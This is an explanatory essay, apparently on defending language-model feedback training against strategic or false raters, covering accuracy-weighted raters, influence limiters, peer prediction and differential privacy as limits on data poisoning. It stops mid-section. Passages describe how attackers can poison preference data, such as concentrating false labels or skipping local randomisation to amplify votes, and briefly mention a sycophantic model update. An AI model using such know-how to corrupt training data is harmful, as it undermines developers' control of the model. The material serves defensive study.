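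Freeman and colleagues tested WSU on forecasts from FiveThirtyEight's public contest on American football games. In the 2018–2019 season, 302 people made a forecast for all 267 games. WSU did almost exactly as well as the ordinary linear update, but Hedge did better than both. Each method used the same recorded forecasts, so the test measured how much accuracy is lost by using WSU when people's reports stay the same. It did not measure how much more honest people's reports would be under WSU.

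Raters who care about their influence in every later round can still gain by misreporting under WSU, though the gain was negligible in the examples that Freeman and colleagues found. Their alternative, ELF-X, holds a lottery for each past event, in which more accurate raters are more likely to win, and follows the rater with the most wins. Under ELF-X, even raters who look far ahead do best by reporting honestly. But nobody had proved that its average regret vanishes, and it did worse than WSU on the football forecasts, especially with many raters. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) aims for both honest reporting and vanishing regret, assuming that raters' beliefs in different rounds are independent.

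### Hao and Duan's mechanism

Hao and Duan brought accuracy-based weights to language models in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) and extended the method in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026). Each round has three stages:

1. Raters see a set of prompts, each with two responses, and report the probability that a given response is the right one.
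2. The developer averages the reports using the current weights, and trains the policy on the averages with DPO.
3. The developer learns the true answers and updates the weights.

In one of their examples, a navigation service asks drivers whether a road is congested and later checks their reports against sensors in the pavement. If rater i gives the report r_ij on question j, the true answer is y_j and the round has n questions, the new weight is

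$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r_{ij}-y_j)^2\right)$$

Everyone starts with a weight of 1. The weights never rise, but those of accurate raters fall more slowly, so their share grows.

The proof of truthfulness uses the formula for expected squared error to show that an honest report gives the highest expected weight in the next round. Every later weight is a multiple of that one, so a misreport would reduce all of them.

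This argument assumes that raters care about their raw weight, which fits raters paid in proportion to it. It does not fully cover raters who want to sway the average, because Freeman and colleagues' example of a profitable misreport uses the same update. Hao and Duan write that earlier methods without payments did not guarantee vanishing regret in this kind of setting. However, WSU does guarantee it, and is exactly truthful for raters who consider only their share of the weight one round ahead.

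To bound the regret, Hao and Duan track the total weight of all raters. The total can never fall below the best rater's weight, which declines slowly because that rater makes few mistakes. But it falls quickly whenever the weighted average of the raters' losses is high. The average therefore cannot stay much worse than the best rater for long. The calculation gives

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{9\,\eta\,T}{8}$$

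A small step size makes the first term large because the developer takes a long time to find the best rater, while a large one increases the second term because the developer overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = (2/3)√(2 ln K/T), which limits the regret to 3√(T ln K/2).

With five raters and 500 rounds, the limit is about 60, or 0.12 per round. That is a loose guarantee, because a rater who answered 0.5 to everything would lose only 0.25 per round. After 50,000 rounds, the limit falls to 0.012 per round. The limit applies to the accuracy of the averaged labels and does not bound the quality of the trained policy.

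### What the comparison with other methods shows

Hao and Duan contrast their mechanism with expectation-maximisation (EM), a common way to combine crowd workers' reports. EM estimates the true answers from the reports, scores each rater against those estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats. Because EM scores raters without access to the true answers, a rater who expects the majority to say yes can raise their score by saying yes, even if they think the answer is no.

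Hao and Duan calculate the regret for a case in which one rater is always right and the others are always wrong. EM can then settle on the majority's answer and lose 1 in every round. The best rater loses nothing, so the regret over T rounds is T. A median also fails here, because the middle report is wrong whenever most reports are.

These examples prove that regret can grow linearly, but they don't show that it usually does. EM and the median may work well when raters are mostly reliable. The comparison is also uneven, because only Hao and Duan's mechanism uses the true answers. A developer who had those answers could also use them to grade raters in EM.

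Their simulation of Hedge is harder to explain, because Hedge does use the true answers, yet with 50 raters its average regret did not fall over time. If there were 500 rounds, their step size would be about 0.08, and a rater whose belief was 0.8 would get the highest expected weight by reporting about 0.81. That exaggeration should barely affect the average. The simulated raters may have exaggerated more than was in their interest.

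### Experiments with language models

The 2024 experiment used a Reddit summarisation task, but with randomly generated labeller preferences and correct answers. In the 2026 simulation, five raters answered 20 questions per round. The best rater's reports were within 0.1 of the truth, and the worst rater's were off by 0.75 to 0.85. After 500 rounds, the best rater had over 90% of the total weight.

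Hao and Duan then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, to say whether a radio channel was busy or idle. The data covered about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions. The "raters" were beliefs based on radio measurements, not people. Each of the 20 rounds had 20,000 training and 5,000 test examples. Their mechanism beat all the alternatives, including EM, Hedge and a method for weighting experts published in 2025, and the median came second. The lead over the median held with 15 and 25 raters and with larger versions of GPT-2.

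Hao and Duan plot these results without listing the values. Their measure, the "win rate", is the share of test questions that the trained model gets right and the original GPT-2 gets wrong. It is flawed because it leaves out questions that the original gets right and the trained model gets wrong. If the original model were right half the time, a model that reversed all of GPT-2's answers would have a win rate of 50%, the same as a perfect model.

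The theoretical guarantee is also weak for so short an experiment. With five raters and 20 rounds, the upper bound on regret is 0.6 per round, more than twice the loss from always answering 0.5.

### When only one rater reports in each round

With ordinary chatbot ratings, a developer often can't compare several raters on the same response. Freeman and colleagues designed a version of WSU for this case, in which the developer consults one rater per round and occasionally picks one at random to keep learning about the others. Their upper bound on its regret grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for a bound that grows like √T. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) studies how low this method's regret can go, and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) puts its worst-case regret at order T^(2/3)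 or more, whatever settings the developer chooses. This doesn't rule out a different truthful method with lower regret.

Hao and Duan claim a √T limit for their one-rater mechanism, but the proof has a gap. One step replaces 1/K with 2β/K, where β controls how much the developer explores. This is valid only if β is at least one half, but they assume it is at most one half and make it shrink over time. In their simulation with five raters and 2,500 rounds, β is about 0.04. Without that step, the argument leaves a term that can grow in proportion to T. In the simulation, the mechanism found the best rater and ended up choosing them nearly 80% of the time, so it may work better than the proof shows.

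### When the true answer is unreliable

Hao and Duan also consider a check that gives the wrong answer with probability q, where q is below one half. A rater then does best by reporting a value closer to 0.5 than they believe. If q is 0.1, a rater who believes 0.8 should report 0.74. The limit on average regret rises by 2q, or 0.2 in this case, which is nearly as much as someone would lose by answering 0.5 every time.

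This result assumes that the errors are independent of the raters' reports. Pavement sensors may meet that condition, but the 2024 version of the mechanism takes the true preference from customers' experience with the deployed policy. A manipulator who is also a customer could influence the answers that determine the weights. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

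A check can also be consistently biased. If customers tend to approve of flattery, a rater who predicts that they will prefer the flattering answer gains weight over one who reports that the blunt answer is better. The scoring rule rewards raters for predicting the check's result, whether or not the check measures what the developer wants.

### Raters who want something other than influence

The incentive to be honest depends on raters valuing their weight for its own sake. Hao and Duan cite the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who overstate small chances of rain, as an example of people exaggerating to gain influence. Roughgarden and Schrijvers suggest instead that forecasters might turn a 5% chance of rain into 25% because the public dislikes being surprised by rain. A lower accuracy score would not deter a forecaster who mainly wanted to avoid complaints.

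A rater who wants to change the policy cares about their weight only because it helps them do that. At some point they will want to use it, and a rater who is about to leave has no reason to protect it.

A trusted rater may lose very little weight by lying occasionally. With five raters and 500 rounds, Hao and Duan's step size is about 0.053. Suppose a rater with 90% of the weight answers 20 questions in a round, 19 of them accurately, and lies completely on the other one. The lie adds 0.05 to their average loss, so they lose only about 0.27% of their weight. If the true answer to that question is 1, and the trusted rater says 0 while everyone else says 1, the weighted average label is only 0.1.

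The regret limit caps the total damage if at least one accurate rater stays honest, because the underlying calculation holds whatever the others report. But the cap is high, allowing the equivalent of about 1,200 completely wrong labels out of 10,000 in this example, on top of the accurate rater's own errors. A manipulator could concentrate the wrong labels on a single subject.

### When no true answer exists

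Many questions, such as which of two poems is better or how blunt a chatbot should be, have no answer that a developer can look up later. The developer could instead get answers to a random sample of questions from trusted experts and score the raters on that sample. As long as raters can't tell which questions are in the sample, they still do best by predicting the experts' answers. The weights then favour raters who agree with the experts, so the developer has in effect chosen whose preferences count.

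*Peer prediction*, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores reports without needing the true answer. The developer uses each report to predict what another rater will say, and scores the report by how accurate that prediction is.

Suppose half of all responses are good and each rater independently judges a response correctly 80% of the time. A rater who thinks a response is good should expect another rater to agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The developer converts a report of "good" into a 0.68 forecast that the other rater will say "good", converts a report of "bad" into a 0.32 forecast, and scores the forecast by its squared error against the other rater's report. If the other rater is honest, a rater who thinks the response is good has an expected loss of 0.22 for reporting "good" and 0.35 for reporting "bad".

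If one rater is honest, the other scores best by being honest too, but raters can score better under other arrangements. If both say "good" every time without reading anything, each loses only 0.10. Raters who share a chat group could easily agree to do this. The developer also needs to know the probabilities to set up the scores, and these are hard to know for a new kind of question. The method works only on raters who care about their scores, so it doesn't protect against someone willing to accept a poor score to change the policy.

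### Limiting what a new account can do

A rater with a bad record can often open a new account, and Hao and Duan's update would reward this if newcomers started at the original weight of 1. An honest rater with a loss of 0.16 per round has a weight of about 0.014 after 500 rounds, so a newcomer would start with more than 70 times that weight.

Hao and Duan instead analyse a newcomer who starts with less weight than an established rater. They prove that a more accurate newcomer eventually overtakes the established one, and call this adaptation quick. But if the newcomer starts with a tenth of the established rater's weight and has 0.1 less loss per round, their upper bound on the catch-up time is about 430 rounds at the same step size, or more than eight years with the weekly updates they suggest.

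The main earlier solution to both problems is the *influence limiter*, which Resnick and Sami proposed in 2007 for recommender systems. In that setting, the true answer is the user's own later opinion of the item. Each rater's account has a reputation R that starts very low. The system goes through the raters in order and updates its forecast after each one. A rater can move the forecast only a fraction R of the way towards where their report would otherwise take it, until R reaches 1 and they can move it all the way.

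When the true answer arrives, the system takes the squared error of the forecast before the report and subtracts the squared error of the forecast the rater was pushing for. It multiplies the difference by the same fraction and adds the result to the rater's reputation, R. Suppose the forecast is 0.5 and a rater with a reputation of 0.1 pushes for 0.9. The forecast moves to 0.54. If the true answer is 1, the rater's reputation rises to 0.124. If the true answer is 0, it falls to 0.044.

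A rater always loses at least as much reputation as the damage they do to the forecast. In the second case, the forecast's squared error rises by about 0.042, while the rater loses 0.056. Reputation can't fall below zero, so an account's net damage (the damage it does minus the help it gives) can't exceed its starting reputation over any number of rounds. A rater who builds up trust and then abuses it must first have improved the forecasts by about as much as they later worsen them. A thousand new accounts that each start at 0.001 can together do at most 1 unit of net damage, equivalent to turning one perfect forecast into a completely wrong one. Differential privacy also has to allow for linked accounts, because its protection weakens as they jointly supply more records.

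However, the limiter counts all errors equally, while a manipulator may care more about some than others. A rater with full influence could lower the squared error on 20 routine forecasts by 0.05 each, then use the credit to ruin one forecast about whether a piece of code is safe. The total squared error would be no higher than if the rater had never taken part, but the developer might be much worse off.

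The limiter also discards useful information, because the system can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a fake one. If an honest rater starts at 0.001 and each report would improve the forecast by a steady 0.05 at full influence, their reputation grows by 5% per round and takes about 142 rounds to reach 1. Starting accounts at a millionth would make the system safe against a thousand times as many fakes, but would double the wait to about 283 rounds. Most occasional chatbot users would never take part in that many rounds. In a 2008 paper, Resnick and Sami proved that any system that prevents n fake accounts from doing more than c units of damage must discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows at least as fast as log(n/c).

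## Differential privacy as a limit on one record's influence

Differential privacy adds randomness to training so that changing any one record has little effect on the probability of any result. Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2006 to protect the people whose data goes into a statistic or a model, but the same property limits what a false record can do. The influence limiter restricts each account according to its past accuracy, so it needs a history of the account's reports and true answers to check them against. Differential privacy needs neither.

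### The definition

Let M be a training method that uses random numbers, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The method is *ε-differentially private* (ε-DP) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.11, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.72. If training on D′ has a 10% chance of producing a policy that favours a certain company, the chance when training on D is at most about 11% at ε = 0.1 and 27% at ε = 1. The bound also holds with the datasets swapped, so the probability can't fall by more than the same factor either.

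A weaker version, *(ε,δ)-differential privacy*, adds a number δ to the right-hand side, which lets a few very unlikely outcomes exceed the e^ε limit. Developers usually make δ tiny, such as 0.00001.

To protect a rater's privacy, a developer has to stop anyone who sees the trained model from working out how that rater voted. This is possible only if training would produce any given model with about the same probability whichever way the rater voted. A privacy guarantee therefore also limits how much one record can influence the trained model. It covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, so it holds whether that record is honest or false, and even if the attacker knows all the other records.

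Under majority rule, one rater can decide a close vote. The *exponential mechanism*, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, limits that influence by picking each response with a probability proportional to e^(ε × votes/2). Suppose 60 raters prefer response a and 40 prefer b. At ε = 0.1, a wins 73% of the time. If one of its supporters switches to b, a still wins 71% of the time, but if ten switch, its chance drops to 50%. With 600 votes against 400, a wins more than 99.9% of the time, and one switch makes almost no difference. More data therefore lets a developer keep ε small and still get a reliable result.

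Once a developer has a private result, they can process it in any way without weakening the guarantee, as long as they don't use the original records again. If the reward model is private, for example, a policy trained only on its scores is private too. (Using the same records again adds to the privacy loss.)

The limit on influence also depends on what counts as a record. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) distinguishes methods that protect only the label from methods that protect the prompt, both responses and the label. Label privacy limits the influence of a recruited labeller's votes but not of a chatbot user's choice of prompt, so a developer who trains on users' ratings needs the broader protection.

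### Clipping and noise in training

For neural networks, the usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes how each training step uses the data:

1. Draw a random batch of records and compute a separate gradient for each one. The gradient gives the direction and strength with which that record pushes the model's parameters.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C. This is *clipping*.
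3. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise, in proportion to C.
4. Move the parameters by a small step in the resulting direction.

Write g_i for the gradient of record i, B for the batch, η for the step size and ξ for the noise. The update is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \xi\right)$$

Suppose C is 1 and the batch holds 64 records. An attacker who replaces one record can shift the average by at most 2/64, or about 0.03, even if the false record's gradient had a length of 50 before clipping. The noise then makes that shift hard to distinguish from chance.

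Clipping alone does not give differential privacy. Without noise, two datasets that differ in one record could still produce recognisably different models, and small differences at each step might grow over thousands of steps. The developer also has to choose the clipping limit C carefully, because a low one distorts many gradients from honest feedback and a high one requires more noise. Software such as the open-source library Opacus calculates how much noise is needed for a chosen ε and δ, taking into account that training uses each record several times.

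Cho and Sun argue that this method suits reward models better than policies. In DPO, a record's gradient depends on the gradient of each response's log probability, which can be extremely large when the response is rare. The developer must therefore clip often, which biases training. If a reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, and each response's feature vector has length at most L, no record's gradient can be longer than 2L. The developer can then set the clipping limit at 2L without changing any gradient.

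Clipping may still help protect DPO against false reports, because it limits the extra weight DPO gives to reports that contradict the policy.

### How much a few false records can achieve

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) derives a limit on poisoning from the definition of differential privacy. It represents the attacker's aim as a cost that falls as the trained model gets closer to what the attacker wants. Because training is random, the attacker tries to minimise the expected cost, J. The attacker knows all the training data, the learning method and how the learner generates its noise, but not the random numbers the learner will draw.

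The proof is short when the cost can't be negative. The expected value of such a quantity is the area under the curve that shows its probability of exceeding each level a:

$$J(D) = \int_0^\infty P(\text{cost} > a)\, da$$

Changing one record can reduce each of those probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so it can reduce the whole area by at most the same factor. An attacker who changes m records moves through a chain of m datasets, each one record away from the last, and loses at most a factor of e^ε at each link. If D̃ is the poisoned dataset,

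$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{-m\varepsilon} J(D)$$

An attacker therefore has to change at least (ln 2)/ε records to halve the cost. The table gives this lower bound for three privacy levels, along with the bound for a 90% reduction.

| ε | Fewest records to halve the cost | Fewest records to cut it by 90% | Least cost remaining after 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70 | 231 | 37% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 24 | 0.005% |
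| 1 | 1 | 3 | practically zero |

These are minimums, and a real attack may need many more records. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of false records grows. At ε = 0.1, it offers some protection against seven false records and almost none against 100. Hillel and colleagues used 200 poisoned records in many of their experiments. To guarantee that 200 records could not halve an attacker's cost, a developer would need an ε of about 0.0035.

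The definition also limits how much an attacker can raise the chance of an outcome they want, and this second limit is sometimes much stronger. Suppose training on honest data at ε = 0.1 has a 95% chance of producing a policy that rejects a false claim and a 5% chance of producing one that accepts it. Let the attacker's cost be 1 if the policy rejects the claim and 0 if it accepts it. By the formula above, the chance of rejection after seven false records is still at least 47%. But the second limit allows the chance of acceptance to rise only to about 10%, so the chance of rejection is at least about 90%. After 30 false records, the limit on acceptance reaches 100% and no longer helps, while the original formula still guarantees about a 5% chance of rejection.

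All these limits are relative to what the same private method would have learned from honest data. They do not guarantee that the honest result is good. For example, a method that ignored the data and picked a policy at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, and no attacker could influence it.

For (ε,δ)-differential privacy, the cost must also have a maximum, J_max. If the cost is never negative, Ma and colleagues prove that

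$$J(\tilde D) \ge \max\left\{e^{-m\varepsilon}\left(J(D) + \frac{J_{\max}\,\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right) - \frac{J_{\max}\,\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\; 0\right\}$$

When δ is 0, this is the earlier formula. When δ is positive, the attacker might reduce the cost to zero, which is impossible under the stronger definition unless the cost was already zero. In the example, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the guarantee disappears once the attacker changes 93 records. For smaller attacks, a δ this small makes little difference.

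### Attacks on private learners

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners to see how much damage was possible in practice. They tested two simple methods, logistic regression for yes-or-no predictions and ridge regression for numerical ones. They made each private either by adding a random term to the objective the learner minimises or by adding noise to the trained model.

The attacker picked which records to change, either by how strongly each one affected the cost or by solving an easier version of the problem in which every record could change a little. The attacker then adjusted the chosen records step by step to lower the expected cost, keeping their values within the normal range so they would not stand out.

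In one experiment, the learner had 317 artificial data points and an ε of 0.1, and the attacker tried to make it agree with a different set of labels. The attacker's loss was lower when the learner agreed more closely with those labels. Changing ten points brought the loss to 0.49, and changing all 317 brought it to 0.32. Ma and colleagues conclude that ten changes were too few to reduce the loss much. The attacks became more effective as the number of changed points rose from 20 to 100, and also as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5 with 100 points changed.

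In a real data set of 310 orthopaedic patients, the attacker tried to make the learner classify ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. By changing up to 100 records at ε = 0.1, the attacker brought the average loss on those ten patients below 0.69, the loss of a learner that gives each label a 50% chance. In a real data set of 1,598 red wines, with ε = 1, the attacker substantially raised the predicted quality of one of the worst wines by changing 100 records, or 6.3% of the data.

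The attacks still fell well short of the theoretical limit. With all 317 artificial points changed, the formula would allow the cost to fall by a factor of more than 10 trillion, but the cost stayed at 0.32. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may not have been optimal, or that the limit is loose because it depends only on the privacy guarantee and not on how the learner works. The second explanation probably accounts for part of the gap, because even an attacker who controls every record can't remove the learner's noise or its penalty on large weights.

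Differential privacy may therefore protect a model better than the formula guarantees. But a stronger attack might do more damage, and the learners tested had at most 11 features, so the experiments don't show how well differential privacy would protect a language model against false ratings.

### Why a rater has little to gain by lying

McSherry and Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) that differential privacy also makes a method approximately truthful. Suppose a rater values each possible policy between 0 and 1 and contributes one record. Let U be their expected utility if they report honestly. By the same argument about areas, a false report can raise the rater's expected utility to at most e^ε U. The gain is therefore at most

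$$(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,U \le e^{\varepsilon}-1$$

In the terms used earlier for labellers, the method is γ-strategyproof with γ = e^ε − 1, which is about 0.01 at ε = 0.01 and 0.105 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, γ is 1.72, which is no limit because utility can't rise by more than 1. Applying the argument to the gap between the rater's utility and 1 gives a tighter limit of 1 − e^(−ε). At ε = 1 this is 0.63, which still allows a large gain.

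Differential privacy avoids some of the median's difficulties. The developer does not have to know which features matter or be able to set them independently. The theorem that exactly strategyproof methods must sometimes perform very badly doesn't apply, because differential privacy guarantees only approximate truthfulness. It also gives some protection against collusion, whereas two labellers who trade votes can defeat a coordinate-wise median. If ten raters with one record each coordinate their reports at ε = 0.01, none can gain more than e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105.

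The guarantee is much weaker for a labeller who supplies many records. With 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the limit is useless. To keep that labeller's gain below 0.1, the developer would need an ε of about 0.001 per record, or a guarantee that treats all of one person's records as one unit.

A more basic objection is that under differential privacy a rater also loses almost nothing by lying, because no single report has much effect on the outcome. In the vote with 60 supporters of a and 40 of b, a rater who wants b to win but votes for a reduces b's chance by only about two percentage points. A small bribe, or the time saved by not reading the responses, could easily matter more to them. Approximate truthfulness means that a rater has little reason to lie to change the policy, but it doesn't give them a reason to be honest.

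Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz answered this objection in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2012). Their solution is to use a private rule most of the time and, with a small probability q, a different rule that makes any lie costly. If a lie costs at least g under the second rule, honesty is the best strategy whenever

$$q\,g > (1-q)(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

With ε = 0.01 and g = 0.5, a q just above 2% is enough for exact truthfulness, and the developer still uses the private rule about 98% of the time.

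It is difficult to find a rule that punishes lies without knowing the truth. Nissim and colleagues consider settings where people act after the decision, such as by choosing which of several new libraries to use. The punishing rule holds people to the choice that would suit the preferences they reported, so someone who lied about where they live may have to use a distant library. A chatbot developer might imitate this by giving some users a personal version of the model that follows their own ratings. This could deter a user who wants good answers for themselves, but not an attacker who only wants to change the answers other people get.

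### Who adds the noise

DP-SGD relies on a trusted collector. Raters send their true votes to the developer, who adds noise during training. This is the *central* model of privacy, and it doesn't protect raters from the developer.

In the *local* model, each rater randomises their own label before sending it. The usual technique is *randomised response*, which Warner proposed for sensitive survey questions in 1965. The rater, or software on their device, sends the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, the label is true 73% of the time. At ε = 0.1, it is true only 52.5% of the time, so a single label reveals very little.

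The developer can correct for the flips because they know how often these happen. If a vote for a counts as +1 and a vote for b as −1, randomising shrinks the expected average by a factor of

$$c(\varepsilon) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Multiplying the observed average by c(ε) gives an estimate that is correct on average. The factor is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and about 20 at ε = 0.1. But it also magnifies chance errors, so the developer needs roughly c(ε)² times as many labels for the same accuracy, which is nearly five times as many at ε = 1 and about 400 times at ε = 0.1.

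Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, prove that this cost also applies to the trained policy. Their upper bound on the gap between it and the best policy is c(ε) times the bound without privacy. The developer can achieve this bound with an ordinary maximum likelihood method that accounts for the known probability of a flipped label.

Central privacy increases error less than local privacy does. In *Square χPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) find that central privacy multiplies the main error term by about 1 + 1/√ε, compared with c(ε) for local privacy, ignoring constants. By these formulas, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 would require about 100 times as many labels under local privacy, but only about seven times as many under central privacy. In their analysis, central privacy also covers the prompt and responses, while local privacy covers only the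 label. However, their central method has to sample from all possible policies with the exponential mechanism. Nobody can do this efficiently for a large set of policies, so they describe the method as a theoretical benchmark.

### Why it matters when a vote becomes false

Under central privacy, a false vote enters the data before the developer adds noise, so the privacy guarantee covers it like any other record. Under local privacy, an attacker may be able to skip the randomisation and send any label they like. The developer then treats that label as if it had been randomised and multiplies its effect by c(ε), as for every other label.

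A toy calculation shows how serious this can be. Suppose 70% of honest raters vote for response a (+1) and the rest vote for b (−1), so their average vote is 0.4. An attacker casts 5% of a very large number of votes, all for b.

If the false votes go through the randomiser, they shrink by the same factor as the honest votes, and the developer's correction restores an average of 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 0.33, for any ε. If the attacker skips the randomiser, only the honest votes shrink, and the corrected average is 0.95 × 0.4 − 0.05 × c(ε). The table converts these averages into estimated support for a and gives the share of false votes that would produce a tie.

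| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated support, randomiser used | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Estimated support, randomiser skipped | 63.6% | 19% |
| False votes needed for a tie, randomiser used | 29% | 29% |
| False votes needed for a tie, randomiser skipped | 16% | 2% |

At ε = 0.1, an attacker with 5% of the votes can turn a clear majority for *a* into an apparent landslide for *b*. Smaller values of ε therefore strengthen the limit on poisoning when a trusted collector adds the noise, but make an attacker more powerful when raters add their own noise and the attacker can skip this step.

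Several papers from 2025 prove that the order of corruption and privatisation matters for training policies as well as for counting votes. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* shows that, for linear models, learning is harder when corruption comes after privatisation than when it comes before, in both RLHF and DPO. Zhou and colleagues extend the analysis to more general policies. If each label is corrupted with probability α, their upper bound on the resulting loss in policy quality is proportional to √α when corruption comes first and to √(c(ε)α) when privatisation comes first.

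Weng and colleagues improve these to α and c(ε)α. With 1% of labels corrupt, α is 0.01 and √α is 0.1, so the improvement is large when corruption is rare. Neither term shrinks as the developer collects more data, which is expected when a fixed share of the labels is corrupt.

The training method behind these results makes a small change to an existing variant of DPO, replacing the usual logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted preference and the corrected label. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so one false label that contradicts a confident prediction can have a very large effect, whereas the squared loss is bounded. The developer doesn't need to know how many labels are corrupt or whether the corruption came before or after the randomisation.

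But the guarantees assume a fairly weak attacker. Labels are corrupted at random, so the attacker can't pick the most damaging comparisons the way Shi and colleagues did when they reversed safety labels. Weng and colleagues extend the results to training over many rounds, but assume that the attacker does not react to earlier rounds. They leave stronger, adaptive attackers as an open problem. The limits also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, so they are more useful for comparing situations than for predicting the damage to a particular model.

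A developer who randomises labels on raters' devices would therefore want to prevent raters from tampering with the randomising software. Randomising the labels after the developer receives them would remove this problem, but raters would then have to trust the developer with their true votes.

### What privacy costs in quality

The noise that limits the influence of false records also obscures honest ones. Cho and Sun try to reduce this effect by making only the reward model differentially private. An existing language model generates several responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. The developer never trains the policy on the private records, and choosing a response uses only the reward model, so it adds no further privacy loss.

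They tested the approach on Gemma-2B-IT, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They used 32,000 comparisons for training and 8,000 for testing, with δ = 0.00001. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a final layer with 2,049 parameters to produce the reward.

They compared this with private DPO and with a two-stage method that trains a private reward model on half the data and a private policy on the other half. Both alternatives adjusted 102,400 parameters. The table shows how often each method ranked the preferred response in a test pair above the rejected one. Random guessing would score 50%.

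| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private DPO | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Private reward model and private policy | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

Making only the reward model private gave the best results, but the scores are not fully comparable. Cho and Sun judged their own method by the reward model's scores and the other two by how probable the trained policy made each response. A policy can improve its answers without becoming much better at ranking responses by probability.

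The experiment also includes no version without privacy, so it can't show how much privacy reduced accuracy. The reward model's accuracy rose by less than one percentage point when ε rose from 0.5 to 2. Cho and Sun suggest that the unchanged language model limited what the small final layer could learn. If so, noise was not the main limit on accuracy at these settings, and a larger reward model might have been more accurate without privacy but lost more accuracy to the noise.

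In one example, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number, and the preference data favoured a refusal. The private reward model selected a response with an invented number when there were two or four to choose from, and a refusal when there were eight or more. Selecting among responses works only if the original model produces a good one at least occasionally. This dependence on the original model could also limit an attacker, because a distorted reward model can only select answers that the original model already gives.

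When data is scarce, adding privacy can make training produce a policy worse than the reference policy it started from. Cho and Sun measured how often each method did this, using artificial preferences with seven features and running each test 30 times at ε = 1. They scored each policy by its average reward minus the usual penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the reference.

| Penalty weight β | Comparisons | Private reward model only | Private DPO | Private reward model and policy |
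|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 7% | 100% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

With a strong penalty, private DPO did worse than no training in every run, even with 1,000 comparisons. Random changes to the policy do more harm when the penalty is strong, because it applies to them too. But with a weak penalty and only 100 comparisons, private DPO failed least often. The tests did not include a version without privacy for comparison, and some of the failures may be due to the small amount of data.

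Larger datasets should make privacy cheaper. For a reward with d features and n comparisons, Cho and Sun prove that the shortfall in policy quality is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy. The cost of privacy stays no larger than the ordinary error as long as ε is at least 1/√n. With 10,000 comparisons, that allows an ε of 0.01, and an attacker would need at least 70 false records to halve their cost. With a million comparisons, it allows an ε of 0.001, and the attacker would need at least 694. The number of false records that a developer can guard against at little cost therefore grows with the dataset, but only in proportion to its square root. The constants could make the real figures much less favourable, and the proof assumes that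 the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The settings in the Gemma experiment provide far less protection than that. At ε = 0.5, two false records are enough that the poisoning formula no longer rules out halving the attacker's cost, and at ε = 2, one is enough. Such values can be reasonable for protecting a person who contributes a single comparison, but they guarantee almost no protection against someone who contributes a hundred comparisons.

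## Keeping the privacy guarantee over many rounds

Limiting each record's influence is a weak defence against a rater who returns every round. Suppose a developer trains each new policy at ε = 0.01 and accepts one vote per rater per round. One false vote can raise the chance of some outcome from 5% to at most 5.05%. But over 1,000 rounds, which would take about seven months at Cursor's fastest pace, the same rater can cast 1,000 votes, and each can shift the odds a little further. Keeping old votes in the training set causes a similar problem, because one vote then directly affects every later policy.

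### How the limits add up

*Composition* rules describe how such limits combine. The basic rule adds up the values of ε, so a thousand rounds at 0.01 give a total of 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, this leaves practically no limit.

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved a tighter rule in 2010, called advanced composition. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, give it in a form that covers T rounds at the same ε:

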